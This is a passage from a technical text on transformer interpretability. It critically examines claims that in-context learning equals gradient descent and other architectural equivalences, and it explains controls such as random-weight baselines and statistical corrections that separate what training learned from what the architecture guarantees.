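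The equation is less informative when read in the other direction, from attention to gradient descent. If w had started at 2, both predictions would have been correct and both error signals zero. But the definition of an attention head doesn't require its value vectors to be zero when the model already predicts an example correctly. The matrix Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ has the same form as a gradient step whatever the values are, even in a network with random weights, so its form doesn't show that the values measure errors.

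### Weights built by hand and weights found by training

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote down weights for which the values do measure errors. Their task is linear regression, which means predicting y from x when the two are related by an unknown matrix. Each example is a single token containing both x_j and y_j. The key and query matrices keep only the x part, and the value matrix computes the error W_0 x_j − y_j of a small linear model W_0 stored in the weights. With N examples, one layer of linear attention then adds

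(η/N) Σ_j (W_0 x_j − y_j)(x_j · x)

to the y part of the query token. This is exactly the change that one step of gradient descent on W_0 would make to the prediction for x, with its sign reversed. The query token starts with −W_0 x in that place, so reversing the sign at the end gives the updated model's prediction.

The construction shows only that a layer's weights can implement a step of gradient descent. To test whether training finds such weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on a stream of random regression tasks, usually with ten examples of ten-dimensional inputs. The trained layer had the same loss as one step of gradient descent with a well-chosen learning rate, and its predictions were almost identical. Weights partway between the trained and constructed ones did equally well. The match also held for inputs on a different scale from those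 in training.

This experiment could have failed, so its result is an empirical finding about these toy models. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later explained the result by proving that, for linear-regression data, the construction is a global minimum of the training loss for one layer of linear attention. Apart from the query token's attention to itself, the layer can only produce outputs that are linear in the query and quadratic in each example, and a gradient step is the most useful function of that kind.

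The match is looser with more layers. Von Oswald and colleagues report that deeper networks beat plain gradient descent by also learning to correct for the curvature of the loss. They expect their results on linear attention to explain "a limited part of a complex process", but they also propose the broad hypothesis that transformers trained to predict the next element of a sequence learn in context through gradient-based optimisation.

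### The claim about language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made a stronger claim about models trained on ordinary text. They split the context of a linear attention head into the demonstrations (the worked examples in the prompt) and the text of the new question. The head's output is then

(W_0 + ΔW) q

where W_0 comes from the question's own tokens and ΔW from the demonstrations. They call the demonstrations' value vectors "meta-gradients", by analogy with the error signals in the dual form, and conclude that in-context learning is an implicit form of finetuning, which means further training on examples of a task.

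To get this equation, they removed the softmax "for ease of qualitative analysis". Real heads have one, and it changes the result. Let λ be the total attention that a head gives to the demonstrations. Because attention weights add up to one, and if the queries, keys and values stay the same, the head's output is exactly

(1 − λ) × (output without demonstrations) + λ × (output from demonstrations alone)

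The demonstrations therefore scale down the original output as well as adding to it. Because λ depends on the query, no single ΔW describes their effect on all queries.

The evidence for the claim has to come from experiments, and Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with finetuning in two GPT-style models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They used up to 32 demonstrations from each of six text-classification datasets. For finetuning, they made one pass over the same demonstrations and updated only the key and value matrices. They report three kinds of similarity:

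- Of the questions that the model answered correctly only after finetuning, in-context learning also got 86% right in the smaller model and 89% in the larger.
- The two methods changed the attention layers' outputs in similar directions. The changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.186 and 0.225, compared with about zero for random changes.
- The attention scores under in-context learning resembled those of the finetuned model more than those of the original. In the smaller model, the average similarity was 0.442 with finetuning and 0.338 without.

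The first result is weak evidence, because any accurate method would do well on it. On SST2, a set of film reviews, in-context learning in the smaller model correctly answered 92% of the questions that finetuning had corrected, but it also correctly answered 93% of all questions. Finetuning got 74% of all questions right, and the original model got 71%. This difference in accuracy makes it hard to describe in-context learning and finetuning as the same procedure.

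### Untrained networks and a flawed metric

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the other two results and found a problem with the measure for attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output vector to the same length before subtracting the original output, which can make unrelated changes look similar.

Suppose the original output is z, and two procedures change it by adding random vectors r and r′. In a space with many dimensions, z, r and r′ are almost exactly perpendicular. Let r and r′ each have a squared length three times that of z. By Pythagoras, z + r and z + r′ are both twice as long as z. After scaling to length one, the two changes are

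(r − z) / (2|z|) and (r′ − z) / (2|z|)

Both now contain −z, so their cosine similarity is |z|² / (2|z| × 2|z|) = 1/4, even though r and r′ are unrelated. The score depends on how large the changes are, and would be about 0.15 for random vectors of the same length as z. The baseline of zero that Dai and colleagues used was therefore too low. When Deutch and colleagues skipped the scaling, the average similarity in the 1.3-billion-parameter model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

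They then repeated the measurements on a network with random weights. Such a network can't learn from context, so any similarity in it must have another cause. For the attention scores, they compared changes from the original model, because the raw scores are similar to begin with.

| Dataset | Attention outputs, trained | Attention outputs, untrained | Attention scores, trained | Attention scores, untrained |
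|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

On attention outputs, the trained model is clearly ahead only on CB, a very small dataset, so this measure is not evidence for a learned algorithm. The results for attention scores are more mixed, with the trained model leading on SST2, SST5 and Subj, and by a wide margin on SST5. Deutch and colleagues' claim that results for untrained models are "at least as good" therefore holds for most of the output comparisons but not for the attention scores. They also point out that both measures assume a particular correspondence in every layer, so the measures could miss a looser one.

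A structural argument also counts against the claim. In a single forward pass, layer 5 can depend only on layers 1 to 4, but in finetuning its update depends on gradients from all later layers. Deutch and colleagues call this difference layer causality. They tried a version of gradient descent that respects layer causality by updating each layer using its own prediction, read out with the logit lens. Average similarity to in-context learning rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention scores. These values are still low, and part of the gain might come from the new method's larger updates.

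Deutch and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "gradient descent." In von Oswald and colleagues' work, the gradient is taken over the weights of a small linear model that the transformer represents internally. In Dai and colleagues' work, it is taken over the transformer's own weights, which number in the billions. Showing the first kind in a toy model is little evidence for the second kind in a language model.

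### Objections about sparsity, order and behaviour

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) draws a related distinction between the claim that some weights make a transformer perform gradient descent and the claim that any transformer pretrained on text does so. The paper notes that the toy models were trained directly on sequences of examples from the same kind of task they were later tested on, whereas a language model acquires in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text.

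Some of their objections concern the constructed weights. The construction divides by the number of examples, so the weights would have to change whenever the prompt gets longer. Softmax may avoid this problem, because it makes attention an average instead of a sum. They also calculate that at the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, while the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero.

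The sparsity objection is weaker than it looks, because rotating the axes inside a head or in the residual stream can fill a sparse matrix with non-zero entries without changing what the model computes. A fair comparison would use a property that doesn't depend on the axes, such as rank.

Another objection is that language models often answer differently when the demonstrations are rearranged, while order makes no difference to gradient descent on a batch, which adds up the gradients. Deutch and colleagues reply that this rules out only the batch version. Dai and colleagues had trained on one example at a time, which does depend on order. But Shen and colleagues had also tested such variants. With eight demonstrations in ten different orders, they found that in-context learning in LLaMA-7B was considerably more sensitive to order than either stochastic gradient descent or Adam.

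Shen and colleagues also compared the predictions of in-context learning and finetuning. They gave LLaMA-7B between one and eight demonstrations, either in the prompt or as finetuning data, and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens the predictions shared. In-context predictions agreed more with those from a reordered prompt than with those from a finetuned model. This held whether they finetuned the whole model or only one layer's value matrix, where the internal linear model might plausibly be.

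Two features of this experiment limit what it can refute. The finetuning ran for 200 epochs on at most eight examples, which risks overfitting, while the procedure Dai and colleagues had in mind makes a single pass. When Shen and colleagues compared finetuned models with one another, at different learning rates and stages of training, most pairs also shared few of their top tokens, so low overlap alone does not rule out gradient descent.

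Dai and colleagues' claim has thus lost most of its support, though no experiment has ruled out every version of it. Shen and colleagues themselves call the equivalence "an open hypothesis". They could not test every part of the model that might contain an internal learner, and both groups used models that are small and old by current standards.

### A prompt as a change to the MLP weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found an equivalence that needs no simplified attention. It concerns an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first matrix is W. Let a be the attention layer's output for the last token when that token is the whole input, and let a′ be its output when the rest of the prompt is present. They look for a change to W that makes up for deleting the prompt, so that

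(W + ΔW) a = W a′

One solution is

ΔW = W (a′ − a) aᵀ / |a|²

Multiplying ΔW by a confirms this. Since aᵀa = |a|², the product is W(a′ − a), which is the missing term. ΔW is a column times a row, so its rank is one. The only condition is that a is not zero.

Take W to be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, with a = (1, 0) and a′ = (1, 2). The difference a′ − a is (0, 2) and |a|² is 1, so

ΔW = [0 0; 2 0]

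where the semicolon separates the rows. Adding this to W gives [1 0; 2 1], which turns (1, 0) into (1, 2). The MLP's first matrix now produces the same output without the prompt as it did with the prompt.

Many other matrices would do this too. For example, [0 0; 2 2] works, because its second column multiplies a zero. Dherin and colleagues choose the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries, and prove that it is unique and doesn't change what W does to inputs perpendicular to a.

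That property also makes the update specific to one query token. Suppose another query gives (0, 1) without the prompt and (3, 1) with it. The first update leaves (0, 1) unchanged, so this query needs a different update, [0 3; 0 0]. In two dimensions, the sum of the two updates works for both queries, but a third query would generally need a different update. A finetuned model, by contrast, uses the same weights for every input.

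With skip connections, the equivalence also requires changing the MLP's output bias, because the attention output reaches the residual stream directly as well as through the MLP. Dherin and colleagues extend the result to stacks of such blocks. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the original and altered computations agreed to about 10⁻⁶. Because the two computations had to agree whatever the network had learned, this confirms only that the formulas and code are correct.

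Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend the result to every position in the text, to later blocks and to the usual placement of layer normalisation. Each position has its own update. In their general formula, if the MLP receives f without the context and g with it, then

ΔW = W (g − f) fᵀ / |f|²

They note that this change to W has rank one for any f and g, so the formula would work equally well if g came from an unrelated text. For example, a rank-one change could turn the MLP's response to a question about France into its response to a cake recipe. Golden's single-input linear maps raised the same difficulty.

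Dherin and colleagues say that the equivalence also holds for any prompt and for untrained weights. It still holds if a recurrent layer replaces attention, although they describe standard recurrent networks as poor at in-context learning. The equivalence therefore cannot explain why some networks learn in context, since it holds equally for networks that do not.

Dherin and colleagues suggest that methods for editing a model's facts with rank-one weight changes may act on the same mechanism as in-context learning. The shared rank is not evidence for this, because a rank-one weight change can produce any change in a layer's output for a single input.

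### Why any sequence of updates is gradient descent

As the model reads a prompt token by token, the equivalent weights change from W_0 to W_1, W_2 and so on. Dherin and colleagues show that these changes have the form of gradient descent, with a different loss at each step. In a remark that accompanies the result, they explain that this is true of any sequence of matrices. Write G_i for the change from W_i to W_(i+1), choose any learning rate h, and define the loss

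L_i(W) = −trace(G_iᵀ W) / h

The gradient of this loss is −G_i/h, so a step of gradient descent adds exactly G_i.

The same trick works with single numbers. The sequence 5, 2, 9 has changes of −3 and 7. With a learning rate of 1, the first change is a gradient step on the loss 3w and the second is a gradient step on the loss −7w. We could do this for any sequence of numbers, including a random one. These losses have no minimum, and they don't measure success at anything, because we derived each one from the step it is supposed to explain.

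Dherin and colleagues argue that this algebra does not account for several things. The first is the content of each step, which measures how much one more token changes the attention layer's output. If the token has no effect, the step is zero. This quantity is meaningful, but it doesn't show whether the token's influence improves the prediction.

They also show that for linear attention with particular weights, the steps add up to one gradient step on ordinary squared error. This result follows the construction of von Oswald and colleagues and, like it, is a claim about what is possible.

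The rest of their case is experimental and uses small models trained on linear regression. One experiment compared the equivalent weight changes with those from finetuning the MLP on the same examples. Both reduced the test loss similarly, and the changes pointed in similar directions. The results could have differed, so their similarity is better evidence than the formula. The same comparison in an untrained network would show how much of the alignment comes from the architecture.

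Another experiment measured the size of the steps as the prompt grew. The steps shrank smoothly towards zero with attention but stayed erratic with a recurrent layer. Dherin and colleagues take this as a reason why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. Part of the difference may simply be due to averaging, since attention takes a weighted average over the context, and one more item usually changes an average of a hundred items less than an average of ten.

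The most informative experiment tests whether one fixed update can replace a prompt. Dherin and colleagues fitted a single matrix to the separate updates for up to 100 queries, then tested it on 100 new queries. In a one-layer model, the error on new queries fell as the number of fitted queries grew, and approached the error on the fitted ones. This doesn't follow from the algebra, because the exact updates could have differed too much for any single matrix to approximate them. If the result held in large language models, it would support the idea that a prompt acts like a change of weights, and would offer a practical way to avoid reprocessing long prompts.

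### MLP layers as memories

Some equivalences require only new names. An MLP layer's output is Σ_n GELU(w_n · u) v_n. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) call each neuron's input weights w_n a key and its output vector v_n a value. The layer then resembles attention without softmax, over a fixed list of key-value pairs instead of the tokens of a text.

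The terms "key" and "value" can be applied to any MLP, even one with random weights. Geva and colleagues also made the empirical claim that in a trained language model, the keys respond to recognisable patterns in text and the values give high scores to tokens likely to come next. They sampled neurons and asked people to look for patterns in the training passages that activated each one most strongly. The readers found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the upper layers, a value's highest-scoring token matched the word that followed the passage that most strongly activated its key far more often than chance, though in only a small percentage of cases. In the lower layers there was almost no agreement.

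The evidence that keys detect patterns is stronger than the evidence that values store predictions. The weak result for values in lower layers is hard to interpret because it depends on reading them with the unembedding. The logit lens has the same problem in those layers.

### Trained networks as kernel machines

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, applied the same kind of reasoning to training. A kernel machine stores its training examples and predicts by adding up contributions from them, each weighted by its similarity to the new input. Suppose that training moves a network's weights in infinitely small steps down the gradient of the total loss. The network's output y for an input x then changes at the rate

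dy(x)/dt = −Σ_i L′_i (∇y(x) · ∇y(x_i))

where x_i is a training example, L′_i is the slope of its loss with respect to the network's output, and ∇y is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives the final output as its starting value plus one contribution from each training example. The dot product measures similarity, since it is large when the same weights affect both outputs.

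The equation holds both for a network that memorises random labels and for one that discovers a general rule. It therefore doesn't establish Domingos's conclusion that deep networks essentially memorise their training data and use it directly to make predictions. The equation also differs from that of an ordinary kernel machine, as Domingos acknowledges, because the weight on each training example depends on the new input.

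One test is to measure how much the gradients change during training. If they hardly change, the similarity measure is fixed from the start and the network behaves like an ordinary kernel machine. If they change a great deal, training has created the similarity measure, and the formula doesn't explain how. This is probably the case for transformers, because they develop components such as induction heads that they did not start with.

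### Transformers as Bayesian networks

Equivalences of this kind continue to appear. Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, argues that a transformer with sigmoid activations performs belief propagation, a method for updating the probabilities of connected statements. Each statement collects the current probabilities of its neighbours and combines them into a new one. If two independent pieces of evidence give probabilities m₀ and m₁, starting from even odds, the combined probability is

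σ(logit(m₀) + logit(m₁))

where logit(m) = log(m/(1 − m)) converts a probability to log-odds and the sigmoid σ converts it back. Evidence of 0.8 and 0.4 combines to 0.73.

According to Coppola's general theorem, every sigmoid transformer carries out one round of a weighted version of this method per layer, whatever its weights. Coppola proves this by building a graph to match the network, in which each token position is a statement, the attention pattern gives the connections, and the MLP weights give the rule for combining evidence. Coppola writes that "the proof is definitional". The paper describes the graph as a function of the weights, but the graph also changes from prompt to prompt because attention patterns depend on the input.

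Coppola's rule applies the sigmoid to a weighted sum of log-odds, but the MLP defined in the same paper applies its first matrix directly to the values in the stream and contains no logit function. If the stream holds the probabilities 0.8 and 0.4, a sigmoid of their plain sum gives 0.77, while the rule gives 0.73. Storing log-odds in the stream doesn't fix this, because the sigmoid outputs a probability and the next layer would need log-odds again. Coppola reports that the proof checker Lean verified the theorem, but this confirms only that the theorem follows from its definitions, not that the definitions describe a standard MLP. GPT-2 also uses GELU rather than sigmoid, and Coppola accepts that for other activation functions the internal values need not correspond to those of belief propagation.

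Coppola anticipates the objection that the theorem is trivial, and replies that identifying the transformer with belief propagation is a discovery because nobody designed it that way. But if the identification holds for random weights, we can't use it to distinguish a network that reasons well about evidence from one that doesn't reason at all. For an arbitrary network, the graph has no independent meaning that would make its probabilities right or wrong.

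The paper also contains testable claims, including that training finds a good approximation to belief propagation when the task calls for it. Coppola trained a transformer with about 5,000 parameters on 18,000 small random graphs, using the correct probabilities as targets. On 2,000 new graphs, its average error was less than 0.001. This shows what a small transformer can learn, but it provides little evidence about language models, which train on text without such targets. The network also used ReLU, so the theorem about sigmoid transformers doesn't cover it.

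Coppola makes more specific predictions about attention heads in models that reason over structured knowledge. Their QK matrices should have rank one, with each head matching a single index to find the right neighbour. Their OV matrices should copy one dimension of the residual stream into another. Researchers could look for this pattern in trained models, ideally in a form that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The paper's experiments don't include such a test on a language model.

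## Controls that separate architecture from learning

A formula that fits a network with random weights as well as a trained one cannot explain what training achieved. Measurements can have the same problem, because a striking result from a trained transformer may come from what the model learned, its architecture, or the input text. Four checks help separate these sources, and it makes sense to start with the one that takes the least work.

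### Four checks

Before measuring anything, a researcher can try to derive the result without using the weights. If the derivation works, the result is an identity and needs no experiment. For example, the final residual stream in GPT-2, before layer normalization, is always the sum of the embeddings and the layer outputs. A failed attempt proves little, because there may be a derivation that nobody has found. This check also misses results that hold for nearly all weights but not all. For example, two random directions in 768 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, but they could coincide.

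Repeating a measurement on a network with random weights reveals results that do not depend on learning. Deutch and colleagues used this control to find that attention outputs resembled gradient descent about as much in an untrained network as in a trained one, and Wang used it to confirm the chance level for pairs of heads. But a result that also appears with random weights is not necessarily a mathematical identity, because both networks read the same text and the structure of that text could produce the result. The choice of random weights also matters. If they are much smaller or larger than the trained ones, a difference between the networks may come from scale rather than learning.

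A more targeted check removes the architectural feature that might be responsible. A researcher can subtract the feature's contribution from the measurement or train a new model without the feature. Subtraction takes little compute but works only if the contribution separates cleanly from the rest. Retraining can also change other things. For example, when Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 medium, the first token's vector also became much shorter.

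Finally, researchers can state in advance what value would refute their claim. This exposes claims that every possible result would support. The threshold may still be badly chosen, and even a result that passes a well-chosen threshold may have several explanations.

### A similarity of 0.99 between successive layers

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured how well a linear map predicts the residual stream after one block from the stream before it. Let X hold the stream before the block and Y the stream after it, with one row for each token and the average row subtracted from both. Their score is equivalent to

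1 − min_A ‖XA − Y‖² / ‖Y‖²

where A can be any matrix. It equals 1 if a linear map predicts Y perfectly. The scores were close to 1 in every model they tested, including models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families, and the paper gives 0.99 as its main figure. The abstract calls this a "novel linear characteristic exclusive to transformer decoders", meaning models like GPT that predict the next token.

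The residual connection explains most of the score. Each block adds an update U to the stream, so Y = X + U. Suppose the update is perpendicular to the stream and one tenth as long. If the stream has length 1, its new length is √(1 + 0.01) = 1.005, and the cosine between old and new is 1/1.005 = 0.995. Approximating Y by multiplying X by a single number then gives a score of 0.995², or 0.990. The linear fit XA can use any matrix A, so the best score is at least that high, however non-linear the update is.

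The same algebra shows what the score leaves out. Because XA − Y equals X(A − I) − U, where I is the identity matrix, the smallest possible error is the same whether the linear map predicts the whole stream or only the update. The two scores differ because one divides this error by the squared length of the stream and the other by the squared length of the update. For an update one tenth as long as the stream:

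| Share of the update that a linear map predicts | Score for the whole stream | Score for the update alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.990 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.999 | 0.9 |

The architecture still doesn't guarantee a high score, because the weights can make the update any length. If the update is perpendicular to the stream and twice as long, the score is only guaranteed to be at least 0.2. The high score therefore depends on the updates being short, and Razzhigaev and colleagues confirmed that they are by measuring them.

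Even in a network with random weights, the residual stream grows longer than each layer's output, so updates can be short relative to the stream without training. After ten contributions of equal length at right angles to one another, an eleventh is about 0.32 times as long as the stream, and the linearity score is at least 10/11, or about 0.91. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the score gradually fell during pretraining in every model they examined, so training seems to reduce the near-linearity rather than create it.

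The study also removed the suspected feature by subtracting the old stream from the new one, which leaves only the update. The linearity score fell considerably. The paper attributes the original result "partly" to the short updates and describes the linearity as less straightforward than it first appears. This is fair, but the title and abstract give a different impression. The same arithmetic applies to any residual network whose modules make small changes, and the study concentrated on decoders, so it does not support the claim that the linearity is "exclusive" to them.

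Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already reported this similarity in *Deja Vu*. They found a cosine of about 0.99 between successive layers of OPT-175B from the second layer onwards, and attributed it to residual connections. Because the stream changes so little, their system can use one layer's input to predict, while that layer is still running, which heads and neurons a later layer will need. The system more than halved text generation time compared with a fast Nvidia library.

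The score for the whole stream was a poor test of the claim that transformer layers are nearly linear, because with updates this short it could not have fallen below 0.99. The score for the update alone can range from 0 to 1, but it also needs a baseline. A linear map with 768 inputs, fitted to 7,680 tokens, will explain about 10% of the variance in pure noise. Testing the map on new tokens removes this spurious fit from the score.

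### What the arithmetic leaves unexplained

Razzhigaev and colleagues also removed whole blocks, starting with those that had the highest linearity scores. Removing a few did little harm to performance. This result does not follow from the arithmetic, because a short update can still carry the information that decides the next token. They then replaced the removed blocks with linear maps trained to imitate them, and perplexity rose less than it did with removal alone. Some of that advantage may come from the extra training, but the experiments are still evidence that these models can do without the non-linear part of some blocks.

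The average score can also hide rare exceptions. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, the linear map failed badly on a few tokens, giving its errors a long tail. Razzhigaev and colleagues hypothesize that rare, strongly non-linear features on such tokens have a large influence on the model's behaviour.

Two further results concern the update alone, so the length of the stream cannot explain them. Fine-tuning raised the update's linearity in all 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks, by between 0.004 and 0.382. Razzhigaev and colleagues also trained small models with a penalty that pulled the stream vectors of successive layers towards the same direction. This made the streams more alike but the layers' updates less linear, so similarity between layers and linearity within them are evidently different properties. A 650-million-parameter model trained with the penalty averaged 46.1 on a set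 of language tasks, compared with 43.3 without it.

### A pattern that skip connections do not fully explain

Residual connections do not explain every regularity across layers. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, averaged the residual stream vectors at each text position over thousands of passages. In almost every layer of several trained models, the averages for successive positions formed a smooth curve, often a spiral, in a few dimensions of the stream. The curve may appear in so many layers because residual connections carry it up from the position embeddings at the bottom of the network.

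Song and Zhong tested whether residual connections explain the consistent shape, using GPT-2 and 512 random tokens. The residual stream vectors were 10.92 times as long after the first layer as before it, and 109.8 times as long at the end. The starting vectors also had a cosine similarity near zero with those at every later layer. They conclude that residual connections cannot explain the consistent shape.

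The cosine is weaker evidence than it looks, because the new stream is 10.92 times as long as the starting vector. Even if that vector survived intact and the first layer added only perpendicular material, the cosine would be 1/10.92, or about 0.09. The curve's large growth in scale from layer to layer is better evidence. A copied embedding would stay the same size, so the layers must write positional structure of their own. However, the test does not rule out that skip connections carry much of the first layer's positional structure to the layers above.

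They also trained a small transformer on sums written out as digits, and the smooth pattern broke up. The ten lowest frequencies explained about 50% of the pattern of similarities between positions, compared with over 99% in GPT-2 and 84% in a small model trained on Shakespeare. The smoothness therefore does not follow from the architecture alone. It persisted when they fed random tokens to BLOOM, so it doesn't come directly from the input text either. It most plausibly comes from what the model learned from language during training.

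### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-weights check to sparse autoencoders and the dictionaries of features they learn. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

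- the normal trained model
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding matrices kept
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looks different every time it occurs

To score each autoencoder, the researchers sampled 100 of its dictionary features. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote an explanation of each feature from passages that activated it. The model was then given passages with some tokens marked, and had to use the explanation to tell whether the feature was active on the marked tokens.

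For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the version with noisy embeddings scored near chance. Several measures of how well the autoencoders reconstruct activations followed a similar pattern. High scores therefore do not show that an autoencoder has captured anything the model learned.

The noisy version keeps the trained weights but destroys the consistent link between a word and its vector. The scores then collapse, so a mathematical identity can't explain them. Randomising the weights while keeping that link leaves the scores high, which suggests that they depend mainly on structure in the input.

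Random weights can preserve some of this structure. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz, where z is a list of features of which only a few are active, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, so the same few features are active along new directions, where an autoencoder can look for them. MLP layers are not linear, so Heap and colleagues also tested small random networks, whose outputs looked fairly sparse even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. Random networks may therefore add apparent structure as well as preserve it, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect is larger in a random transformer.

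Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activate each feature, and here the dictionaries differed. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represent more abstract ideas. In the randomised models, most features responded to only one token or a few, and this did not change with depth. A feature that responds only to the word "the" is easy to explain, so it can score highly without revealing anything about learning.

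Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders may capture more from trained models than from random ones, and they criticize only the average scores. Bricken and colleagues did find that explanation scores differed between a trained one-layer transformer and a random one, and the gap was also larger in Heap and colleagues' smallest models. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted meaningful structure much better from trained chess models than from untrained ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because concepts in language are already sparse in the input.

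The method of randomizing the weights also affected the results. In the larger models, randomized versions that matched the means and variances of the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained original did. Heap and colleagues suspect that the untrained original differed more because its weights were a different size. Someone who used only the untrained original as a control would have seen a larger gap and might have attributed an effect of weight size to learning.

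*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model, freezing those parts at random values and training the rest. These versions came within 3% to 8% of fully trained autoencoders at identifying concepts from small groups of features. A version whose dictionary vectors could move only slightly from their random starting points matched, and sometimes beat, ordinary autoencoders at preserving the language model's predictions. Good performance on these tests is therefore weak evidence that the individual dictionary vectors correspond to the model's own features.

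### What the dead salmon shows

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans with methods common at the time. The analysis found brain regions whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had run many tests without correcting for their number, so some were bound to give positive results by chance.

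*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. The paper ran 300 film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and tested many components of the activations for a correlation with the reviews' sentiment. A number of them passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, which about 50 out of 1,000 unrelated components would pass by chance. A simple classifier trained on the activations also predicted sentiment with some accuracy.

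These two results have different causes. The paper deliberately omits a standard correction for multiple tests, and acknowledges that the correction would remove the correlations. The classifier's success is a harder problem because it may be real. Random weights can still give each word a recognisable vector, so a classifier can learn that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews. The classifier would then be detecting information in the input, and its success would not show that the network computes sentiment.

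The paper recommends repeating each analysis on networks that lack the proposed mechanism and comparing the results. For example, if the trained network scores higher than all of 20 random networks, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. On classifiers like the one above, a test of this kind removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

Besides full randomisation, researchers can randomise a single block, shuffle the labels, use a partly trained checkpoint or rotate the activations. Each control tests something different, and some are useless for a given measurement. For example, rotating the activations cannot change how well an unrestricted linear classifier does, because the classifier can rotate its weights to match, so an unchanged score after rotation does not support the result.

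*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the better methods proposed so far, such as limiting the power of classifiers and adding random baselines, are statistical remedies. This is its reply to the objection that interpretability needs better methods more than it needs statistics. The paper exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses without claiming to have tested them. This seems sensible as long as later papers do not cite the hypotheses as findings.

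### Tests that cannot fail

A researcher can use patching to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose the algorithm first checks whether two shapes match and stores the answer. The researcher patches the part of the activations thought to hold this answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of patches that change the output as the algorithm predicts.

To find the right part of the activations, researchers first transform them with an alignment map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if this map can be any function, it can align any algorithm perfectly with any network under fairly mild conditions. One condition is that different inputs always produce different activations.

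A flexible map can carry out the algorithm itself, even if the network has no internal record of whether the two shapes match. If every input produces different activations, the map can identify the input from them and calculate whether the shapes match, so that the answer appears to come from the network. After the patch, it can convert the altered values back into whatever activations make the remaining layers give the required output.

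In experiments, the maps were almost perfectly accurate even for networks with random weights. One task was to predict "Mary" after "John gave a drink to". The maps also worked on new data, so testing on unseen examples does not reveal the problem. The paper recommends linear maps where there is reason to think the model represents the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Running the same search on a random network is also worthwhile, because it shows how much of the accuracy does not depend on the network's training.

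Restricting the map does not guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. XOR can be calculated as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", among other ways. These two methods give the same outputs but use different intermediate steps.

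Méloux and colleagues found that the network implemented both of their candidate algorithms perfectly, as measured by interchange intervention accuracy. Each algorithm also fitted several sets of neurons. When they started from the network instead, many subnetworks reproduced its behaviour without error, and a single subnetwork allowed several interpretations.

Two true-or-false inputs have only four combinations, which leaves few ways to tell explanations apart. A language model allows far more tests but also has far more candidate explanations, so this result does not show how common the problem is in large models. Comparing the trained network with randomly weighted ones would not solve the problem, because a trained network may pass a test that every random network fails and still fit two incompatible explanations. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the remedy depends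 on the cause. Researchers can restrict the space of permitted explanations if it is too large. They need more varied interventions if the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone, as in self-repair.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured whether the 20 most active features of a sparse autoencoder or transcoder stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence. An autoencoder whose features never change would score perfectly on this test while ignoring the model completely. Ladner and Althoff therefore also calculated a guaranteed upper limit, over a range of similar inputs, on how far the autoencoder's output can differ from the activations it is supposed to reproduce.

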